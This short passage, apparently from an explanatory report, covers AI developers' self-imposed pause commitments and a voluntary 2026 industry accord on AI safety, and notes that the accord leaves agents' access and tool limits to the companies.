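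Anthropic still paused some of its work a few months after dropping the pledge. Those pauses covered particular tests and training environments, a much smaller step than halting development. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems that it can't sufficiently safeguard, and describes its summer pause as an example. In each case, the company itself decides whether the condition has been met.

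Outside rules have so far added few restrictions. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these provisions specifies what an agent may see or which tools it may use. An auditor could check whether a company keeps to the limits it has announced, such as training without internet access, but the accord would not stop the company from announcing looser ones.
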